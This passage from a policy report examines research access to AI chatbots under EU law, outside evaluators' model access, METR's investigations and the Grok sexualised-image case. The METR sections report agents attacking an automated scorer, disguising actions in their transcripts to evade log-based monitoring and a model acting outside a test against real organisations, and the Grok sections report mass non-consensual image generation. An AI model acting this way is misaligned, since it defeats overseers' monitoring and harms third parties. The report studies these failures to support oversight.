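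A random sample of 1,500 exchanges in each language would be enough for a useful comparison. If 5% of the Estonian answers and 8% of the Russian ones were wrong, the team would have about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. To keep a few heavy users from dominating the sample, OpenAI should include no more than one exchange per account, which also means the researchers don't need account numbers.

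OpenAI would have to find the election questions with an automated classifier, which might miss more of them in one language than in the other. The team could check this by writing a few hundred test questions in each language and asking OpenAI to run the classifier on them. This would be better than reading chats that the classifier rejected, because those would be private conversations about other subjects.

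The two groups may also ask different types of questions. If Russian speakers ask more about eligibility, which is complicated, the answers they get will contain more errors even if ChatGPT handles both languages equally well. The team should therefore compare answers to the same type of question.

Questions about voting can reveal political opinions, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The application would need a legal basis for using them and an assessment of the privacy risks. The team would do best to propose a secure processing environment from the start. Removing names automatically is not enough, because a user may identify herself in other ways, such as by writing that she is the only vet in a particular village.

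OpenAI might object that answers without a web search fall outside the designation. The team can reply that these answers affect the same voters. If it lost that argument, it could still do a smaller study, because the data will show which answers used a search. OpenAI might also call its instructions trade secrets, so the team asks only for dates and summaries. If users had deleted some chats, OpenAI could say that it no longer had the data, but it would have to substantiate this. The researchers could then ask how many chats were missing in each language.

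If the team applied in early January and the coordinator took the full 80 working days, OpenAI would receive the request in late April, several weeks after the election. Neither Article 40 nor the delegated regulation requires a company to preserve data while a coordinator considers an application, so the team should ask OpenAI to preserve it. The EU could close this gap by letting coordinators order companies to preserve the data.

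### What applicants have received so far

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, mostly data held by social media platforms. Four months later they had approved none, according to a talk on 16 September by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the first eight applications by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

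In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in detail their unsuccessful request for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted reported content, internal moderation guidelines, and public posts that TikTok's own research interface did not reliably provide. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish coordinator refused on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days.

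The application failed on five of the seven conditions. The team had not sufficiently justified the data and time frames, shown its independence from commercial interests or met the security requirements. It had also not adequately explained what it would publish, given the privacy concerns. Its members worked full-time at Dutch universities, but the team failed to prove that they were researchers because the supporting documents were not in one of the Irish coordinator's official languages.

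Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They applied before much of the official guidance existed and treated the application like a request for research funding, although it is a legal procedure that a company can contest in court. They advise other researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is good advice, but coordinators could also help by checking applications on arrival, which would catch a missing translation in days instead of months.

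AlgorithmWatch has waited longer. It first applied for access on 17 February 2024, when the rules for non-public data were supposed to start, to study chatbots before that year's European Parliament elections. The delegated regulation took effect 20 months later, well after the vote.

In the week the rules took effect, AlgorithmWatch applied for data on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google to read the summary. If too few people click through to news sites, they may lose the visitors who pay for their reporting.

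Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for this study. Their claim was probably premature, since Weller said twelve days later that coordinators had not approved any application. AlgorithmWatch has so far shown only what it could find without Google's data. Its searches in September 2025 produced several summaries that still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor. Such searches can reveal errors in the summaries, but they do not measure how often users click.

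Google sent the Commission a risk assessment of AI Overviews before launching them in the EU, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*. AlgorithmWatch had complained that it could not tell whether or how Google had assessed the risks.

On researcher access, the Commission has penalised only failures to share public data. It fined X €120 million partly for such failures, and it has accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress. The fine also covered X's advertising archive and other breaches, so the likely penalty for obstructing researchers alone is unclear. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission cannot punish a company for ignoring a request for non-public data until a coordinator has sent one.

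### What companies object to

Weller said that the platforms had fought the rules. They argued that their data were highly sensitive, that researchers would handle the data carelessly, and that researchers should be accountable for mistakes. Researchers answer that the platforms regularly sell such data. This is a good argument against a social network that sells data, but it would be weaker against OpenAI unless OpenAI also sold users' conversations.

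The request for accountability is reasonable, and the law partly meets it. Researchers must comply with data protection law, and the coordinator can end their access if they stop meeting the conditions. When a team comes from several institutions, universities still have to work out who would be liable for a leak. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe this as a real burden.

Companies also disagree with researchers about what "data" means, a word the DSA does not define. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies use this gap to offer only anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. Totals protect users well, but the Estonian team could not judge the accuracy of individual answers from totals alone. The delegated regulation supports the researchers, since its examples of data include the history of what individual users saw and did.

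Researchers also have to know what to ask for. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the existing ones underdeveloped and highly superficial. Researchers may request data that the catalogues don't list, but someone who has never worked at OpenAI may struggle to describe a record she has never seen.

### Intimate conversations

Privacy is a stronger objection to researchers' access for chatbots than for most social media, because people who tell ChatGPT about an affair or an illness usually don't expect others to read it, as they would with a public post. Users also cannot veto the sharing, because the delegated regulation makes it a legal obligation for the company, which therefore does not need their consent.

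Google is making a similar objection to an order under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, that requires it to give competitors data on users' searches. It appealed against the order in September 2026, and *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes its complaint that it would have to share private search histories "without sufficient anonymization". Article 40 is safer in one respect, because the data go to researchers without commercial interests, for a single project. But it has the same technical problem, because people describe themselves in their own words, and details such as a rare disease or an unusual job can identify them even after their names are removed.

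The public interest in these conversations is also strong. Article 40 could, for example, give clinicians a legal way to read sampled messages in a secure environment and check OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Researchers studying whether ChatGPT gradually encourages delusions would need whole conversations over several weeks, which is far more intrusive.

Coordinators should therefore ask each team to request the least revealing data that would answer its question. Many studies need only totals, and others, like the Estonian one, need single exchanges without names. Coordinators should reserve whole conversations for studies of harms that develop over time. Researchers could also ask users to donate their chats, which solves the problem of consent. But people whose delusions ChatGPT is encouraging may be unlikely to volunteer, so donated chats could make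 this harm look rarer than it is.

### Who and what the rules leave out

Journalists and independent researchers cannot get non-public data unless they also belong to a research organisation. An argument for this restriction is that an institution can pay for security, be held responsible for a leak and discipline its staff. A coordinator would also find it hard to decide who counts as a journalist. But reporters have often exposed harms before academics studied them, and the public data they can still request will be of little use for studying a chatbot. The paperwork also favours large universities with their own lawyers over small institutes and civil society groups that formally qualify.

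The procedure is too slow for researchers to study a sudden fault while it is happening. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, so researchers could only have studied it afterwards, from whatever logs remained. The delay matters less for harms that build up over years, such as news sites losing visitors.

A study of self-harm or delusions would easily fit the list of systemic risks, which covers mental well-being and fundamental rights as well as elections. A bigger restriction is that Article 40 applies only to services the Commission has designated, of which there were 28 after it added ChatGPT. This excludes the housing office's chatbot, even if it treats disabled applicants badly, and a companion app with 10 million users.

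Other scientists will find the results hard to check, because vetted researchers are not allowed to show the data to a journal's reviewers, and a second team that wants to repeat the analysis must apply from the beginning. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that such research may need new forms of peer review. Coordinators could offer a shorter procedure to teams that want to rerun an approved study on the same data in the same secure environment.

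## Outside evaluators' access to the model itself

Reading every ChatGPT conversation would show a researcher how the model answered the questions people had already asked, but not what it could do in response to better ones. Outsiders have to test the model to find that out, and the DSA's right to data does not give them a way to do so.

### What logs cannot show

Suppose an advice centre suspects that the housing office's chatbot leaves disabilities out of its summaries more often when an applicant writes poor English. The software firm's logs would not be enough to test this, because people who write poor English may also have different disabilities or send fewer documents. An evaluator can write one application, make a copy that differs only in the quality of the English, and submit each version 200 times. If 30 summaries of one version omit the disability and only 5 of the other do,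 the difference in English is almost certainly the cause.

Evaluators can learn even less about dangerous abilities from logs. If a filter blocks every request for help with a biological weapon, the logs contain only refusals, so evaluators can't tell from them whether the model could have given useful help. That ability matters once someone gets round the filter or steals the weights.

Tests can show that a fault exists and what triggers it, but not how many people it has harmed.

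### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three depths. With *black-box* access, evaluators send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. *White-box* access lets them examine and change everything inside the model. The table splits these depths into smaller steps and also lists internal documents, which a company can share at any depth.

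| What the evaluator gets | Question it can answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary interface | How does the product treat different users, and can someone get round its safeguards? | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| A version with fewer safeguards | What could the model do for someone who got past the filters? | Whether better prompts would bring out more |
| The model's written reasoning | Did the model fail at a task, or refuse or hold back? | Whether the reasoning matches what drove the answer |
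| Probabilities of answers, and fine-tuning | How likely is a rare answer, and what could further training bring out? | What happens inside the model |
| Weights and full internals | Does the model have abilities or habits that no prompt revealed? | How the company uses and guards the model |
| Internal documents, logs and staff | Are the company's claims about its tests, safeguards and incidents true? | Whatever the company did not record or share |

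An evaluator who only samples answers can easily miss rare behaviour. With grey-box access, she can read the probability of a particular one-word answer from a single request, even if the model gives that answer only once in 10,000 tries. This works less well for long answers, which the model could word in many ways.

Black-box tests can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks through the API. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model probably still could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and based this judgement partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

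Some failures would not show up in any test of a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Even an evaluator with the weights and unlimited time would not have found the gap, because it was in the company's systems, not the model.

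Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model with information from the company in a scale of three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as test methods and error rates of filters | Models with a large jump in capability |
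| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

They also stress that evaluators need enough time. The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week. Evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious problems, because they don't have time to build new tests or rerun failed ones. Five days of deep access may therefore be less useful than a month of ordinary access.

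In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a different scale, which uses four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to measure how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an examination of the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

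The second scale is a useful check on the first, because an evaluator could have white-box access to a model but no way to verify that it is the one customers use. Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. The paper's comparison with other industries is still fair, since investors do not accept company accounts without an outside audit.

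### What the Code promises evaluators

Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice contains a promise about access after release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to:

- the version on the market that is most capable in ways relevant to the systemic risk
- that version's written reasoning, if it has any
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning

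Developers can provide access through an API, on their premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights. They have to publish their criteria for assessing applications, which can be stricter for the version with few safeguards. They may not train on the evaluators' prompts or the model's replies without permission.

Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators in court or by technical means such as closing an account. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. The procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, about six weeks, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would make the risk materially worse.

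There is an exception for models that are at least as safe as one the signatory has already assessed, and small companies can ask the AI Office for help. The promise itself has bigger limits. It does not put a number on "adequate". Everything on the list is what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, so evaluators are not entitled to probabilities, fine-tuning or internal documents unless the company publishes the weights. The promise also covers only versions on the market. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Measure 3.5 would therefore not have given anyone access to it.

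In August 2026, the AI Office asked developers, among other things, how much access they give outside evaluators. The answers are not public, so the main evidence of how signatories behave is company announcements and the evaluators' reports.

### Who gets in

Mozilla mapped researchers' access to closed models in 2024 and found that developers usually offered free credit for the ordinary API. OpenAI's programme gave up to $1,000, enough for a modest experiment on a released model under the usage rules that apply to any customer.

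By 2026, a few invited organisations had far more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with the safety research group Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

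Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it announced that it had begun to give a six-person METR team "employee-like access", with company equipment and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models, including the ways such tests go wrong, and to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company.

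Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

These arrangements give deeper access than Measure 3.5 requires, but to very few people. A university lab that wants to test a released model without its safeguards still needs the Code's application route, because an invitation to METR doesn't give the lab access. The criteria need to be clear enough for the lab to judge whether applying is worthwhile.

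### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, METR called on AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to allow deeper investigation of the most serious ones. The Decoder covered the proposal as a response to the Hugging Face break-in. The following evening, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research began work at OpenAI's offices.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had planned two days for the investigation but invited the team back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, bringing the total to six days. The team received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, or search the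 company's systems themselves.

The return visits improved the evidence. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, so it left out many agents that had used the message board. Before the last visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search that found nearly 1,200. The team then drew 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript each one came from, and concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Few outside reviewers get to check a company's selection this way.

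METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said that the models were after the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they had already worked out how to generate the answers and were mainly trying to understand the automated scorer. They mistakenly expected it to read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained the wrong way. They could have got full marks without attacking anyone. The correction matters to engineers trying to prevent a repeat, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

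The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, they disguised some of their actions, although only in small and obvious trials. Any monitoring method that relies on logs could therefore miss some of what an agent did.

OpenAI chose the dates of the investigation, and both sides agreed to leave out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and how well the company had investigated it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

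METR's team of three could not have read all the material in six days, because each person would have needed to read about 70 transcripts a day, many of them millions of words long. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to do most of the reading. The model made errors that the team missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled the team on purpose. A different company's model would have been a better choice if OpenAI had been willing to let its transcripts be sent outside the company.

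### What the public version left out

METR's October review of Anthropic involved much less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the company's August report and ran no tests. They agreed on the terms before Anthropic's new scheme began. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts.

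Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. The best guess of Jurkovic and colleagues was that "low" was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

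The internal version contained examples withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the published report would therefore have overrated the monitoring, even if everything in the report was accurate. This is probably the best argument for giving evaluators documents as well as models.

Two reviews in November drew on much deeper access, but readers could see less of the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration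 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In March, METR (2026) had gone further with another Anthropic report and assessed the company's redactions, including their scope and the reasons given for them. Such disclosures tell readers how much they are taking on trust, but readers still cannot check METR's interpretation of the removed evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access, or the AI Office, could check whether METR's was reasonable.

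### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Rules for financial auditors would probably force some METR staff to step aside.

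Money seems to be a smaller problem. METR took no fee from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 in free API credits to analyse the data. That was less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments it had raised in the six months to August.

METR's record also suggests that it does not simply approve what companies write. In May, METR (2026) stated publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic planned changes to the report. The October review was more direct in its criticism.

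Evaluators' dependence on companies for access is harder to remove than financial dependence. METR writes that, while editing the OpenAI report, it knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls on drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but this is the pressure that critics worry about, and a ban on owning shares would not relieve it.

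Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and new ways to pay for audits. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees companies' financial auditors. These measures would help, but companies could still refuse to admit evaluators. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint evaluators itself, which removes that choice for models on the EU market.

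### Leaks, accidents and cost

Every additional person with deep access is another possible source of a leak. Evaluators who fine-tune a model or probe its filters produce a collection of working attacks that would be useful to criminals. Even the probabilities a model assigns to its answers can reveal details of its design. Evaluators who visit several companies, as METR does, may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Attackers stole one of METR's API keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though the key only gave access to public models and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

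Companies can limit these risks without refusing access. Charnock and colleagues suggest interfaces that allow deep tests while the weights stay on the company's servers, accounts that expire, records of who opened which file, and rooms where evaluators read documents on site. Besides confidentiality, companies have to consider what the model might do during a test. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluators had switched off Claude Mythos 5's cyber safeguards and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default. Evaluators who ask for a model without safeguards should have to show that their test environment can contain it.

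Evaluations also take up staff time, often when a company is busy with a release or an emergency. OpenAI had to build new datasets for METR while its own investigation was still under way. But this work can also benefit the company. Anthropic had found three break-ins by its models after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While it was assembling transcripts for METR in August, before METR had read any, it noticed a set that the scan had missed. That set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

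### Safe harbours and their conditions

Researchers without an invitation have to use ordinary accounts. When they study ways round a chatbot's safeguards, they send much the same messages as people who want to misuse it, so the provider may close their accounts halfway through the study or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms. A *safe harbour* is a promise or rule that protects good-faith testers from both.

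Safe harbours matter most for critics. Companies seldom invite researchers who have embarrassed them, and their selection criteria can exclude critics without mentioning criticism. Requiring expensive security, a long record of similar work or the backing of a large institution may be enough, since few small labs could match METR's resources. A safe harbour requires little of the provider by comparison and lets people test a product without the provider's approval. Without one, some studies will never begin.

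The case for conditions is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could say it was a test, and a real researcher could publish a working attack before the company has fixed the flaw. Brundage and colleagues therefore want "targeted" safe harbours that apply only to testers who follow established good practice. They also warn against a liability gap. If a tester's agent broke into a hospital's computers, a broad safe harbour might leave the hospital with nobody to sue.

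A provider can avoid most of that gap by waiving only its own claims against the tester, which leaves third parties free to sue. Measure 3.5 takes this approach, and its conditions concern evaluators' conduct rather than their identity or conclusions. But it seems to protect only the evaluators a signatory has selected, who need protection least.

Providers could extend the same terms to anyone who registers an account and a short test plan in advance, keeps a log, and stops if they reach other people's data. Registration should not require approval, because that would again let the provider choose its critics. If the monitoring system flagged a registered account, an employee would compare the activity with the plan before closing the account. Some abusers would register, but the provider would then have a name and a stated plan for each of them. Models without safeguards could do much more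 harm, so it makes sense to require approval for access to them, preferably from someone other than the provider.

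## Making the channels work together

A tester who finds a dangerous fault in a chatbot usually can't make the provider fix it, even if the law protects her. A regulator may have that power but never hear about her test. Monitoring leads to corrections only if people pass cases to someone who can take the next step, and cases can get lost at every handover.

### From a report to a correction

The table follows a case from the first complaint to a check that the fault has gone.

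| Step | Who decides to take it | What evidence is enough | Where cases get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report arrives | The person harmed, or someone helping them | A date, a product and a harm that someone else could check | The report goes to the wrong office, or nobody replies |
| Staff flag a pattern | An analyst at the regulator | Several separate events with something in common, or one very grave event | Staff close reports one by one and never compare them |
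| The regulator questions the provider | A case officer | The pattern itself | The provider answers a narrower question, or its logs expire |
| Researchers test the claim | The researchers, or a regulator that hires them | A plausible claim and a test that others could repeat | The provider refuses data, or approval takes months |
| The regulator inspects | Its head of enforcement | Answers that conflict with outside evidence, or a risk too grave to wait | The fault belongs to another authority |
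| The regulator orders a fix | Its decision-makers, subject to the courts | Proof that would survive an appeal; less for a temporary limit | The provider makes a partial change and the case loses urgency |
| The regulator publishes the result | The same decision-makers | A decision, or a reason for closing the case | A settlement or a claim of secrecy keeps the facts private |
| Staff watch whether the fix held | The analyst who flagged the pattern | The same measurement before and after the fix | Everyone has moved on to the next case |

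The steps can overlap or change order, and researchers often test a claim before any regulator asks about it. Whoever passes a case on should stay responsible for it until the recipient accepts it in writing. Suppose a national authority receives 15 complaints about the housing office's chatbot, mostly from disabled applicants who write poor English. An advice centre's test confirms the fault, but the software firm shows that it comes from the laboratory's model, which only the AI Office can investigate. The AI Office's public complaint tool does not cover models, so the authority should send the complaints, logs and test results itself rather than close its file and refer the applicants there. Meanwhile, it can ask the housing office to have caseworkers check each summary against the application, which doesn't require the laboratory's help.

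### Grok: complaints and counts

In the winter of 2025–26, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced so many sexualised images of real people that it set off nearly every step in the table within a month. Grok has a public account on X, the social network xAI owns. Users could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the altered image publicly.

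One channel had already failed by then. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that AlgorithmWatch asked X in June 2025 for public data on accounts that promote "nudify" tools. X refused, apparently with its standard text, and did not answer a complaint in July. The request did not concern Grok, so the data might not have predicted what followed, but they would have shown outsiders the same kind of abuse six months earlier.

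*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, dates the first official response to 2 January 2026, when French authorities opened an investigation after two members of parliament raised the matter. Requests for Grok to undress people had grown throughout December. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that they surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before 31 December and 4.4 million in the nine days starting that day.

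Researchers produced four counts of the images within about three weeks. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) published AI Forensics' first figures on 5 January. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues published the New York Times' estimate and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group.

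| Who counted | Which images | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | A Google model classified each image, with a manual check of 100 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis |
| Oh | Images posted over 24 hours in early January | Analysis of the account's posts | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |
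| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Two AI models, with a manual check of a selection | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | AI-assisted classification | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or about 3 million over 11 days |

The percentages differ partly because the researchers used different definitions. CCDH counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in swimwear. The last three counts come to roughly 160,000, 200,000 and 270,000 images a day. These figures agree closely enough for a regulator deciding whether to act, especially since the researchers used different samples and methods.

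The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age would widen it. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or prompts, or determined whether anyone had consented.

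Others repeated the numbers without these limits. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, although the figure is an estimate and not every sexualised image meets the legal definition. X could easily challenge a regulator that relied on either description. The regulator could use the estimates to justify an investigation but would need to examine individual images to prove a breach.

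### Grok: fixes and investigations

Regulators questioned X quickly. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted the company on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. On 8 January the European Commission extended an order that X preserve all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026.

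X made its first change the same day, limiting image creation on Grok's account to paying users. This sharply reduced the number of images. On 14 January the company announced that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users (DW quotes the statement). Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok altogether two days earlier.

When AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%, which is good evidence that X had made a real change. But Conger and colleagues found that requests for leotards and one-piece swimsuits still worked. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could generate sexual images in private.

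CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even when X had removed a post, the image stayed available at its direct URL. A fix that prevents new harm should therefore come with a separate deadline for removing harmful material the fault has already produced.

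Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general followed on 14 January, and the European Commission opened its case on 26 January. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, including whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before launching Grok's features (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA mentions Grok. The reports are public, so the Commission could have noticed the omission before December.

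The division between X and Grok then narrowed Ofcom's investigation in Britain. On 3 February Ofcom said that its case could not include xAI, because the Online Safety Act limits its power over images that standalone chatbots create (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, 2026). Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled the spread of the images, but not the company that made them. The UK's privacy regulator opened its own investigation, which may cover part of what Ofcom's cannot.

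Ofcom also tested the product directly. In February, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, it announced a "behavioural audit" in which its researchers would use accounts and devices Ofcom controlled to see how X and Grok behaved. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that the investigation found a gap in X's age checks for pornography. The gap was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X closed it at once. On 14 October Ofcom dropped child-protection duties from the case, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet issued provisional findings.

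The Commission's case on Grok was still undecided in early December. Its case against Meta, opened in April 2024, led to preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would arrive in August 2028. The order to preserve documents, as extended in January, expires at the end of December 2026, so the Commission must renew it unless it already has copies of the documents it needs.

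X's existing EU fine of €120 million is for other breaches. In July, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct them, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules are a better answer than enforcing existing ones.

No authority has published regular measurements of whether the January fixes held, but journalists have provided some evidence. *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (Clubic, 2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early,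 2026) reports that in September a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photos of her to generate new illegal images. Musk has denied knowing of any naked images of minors produced by Grok.

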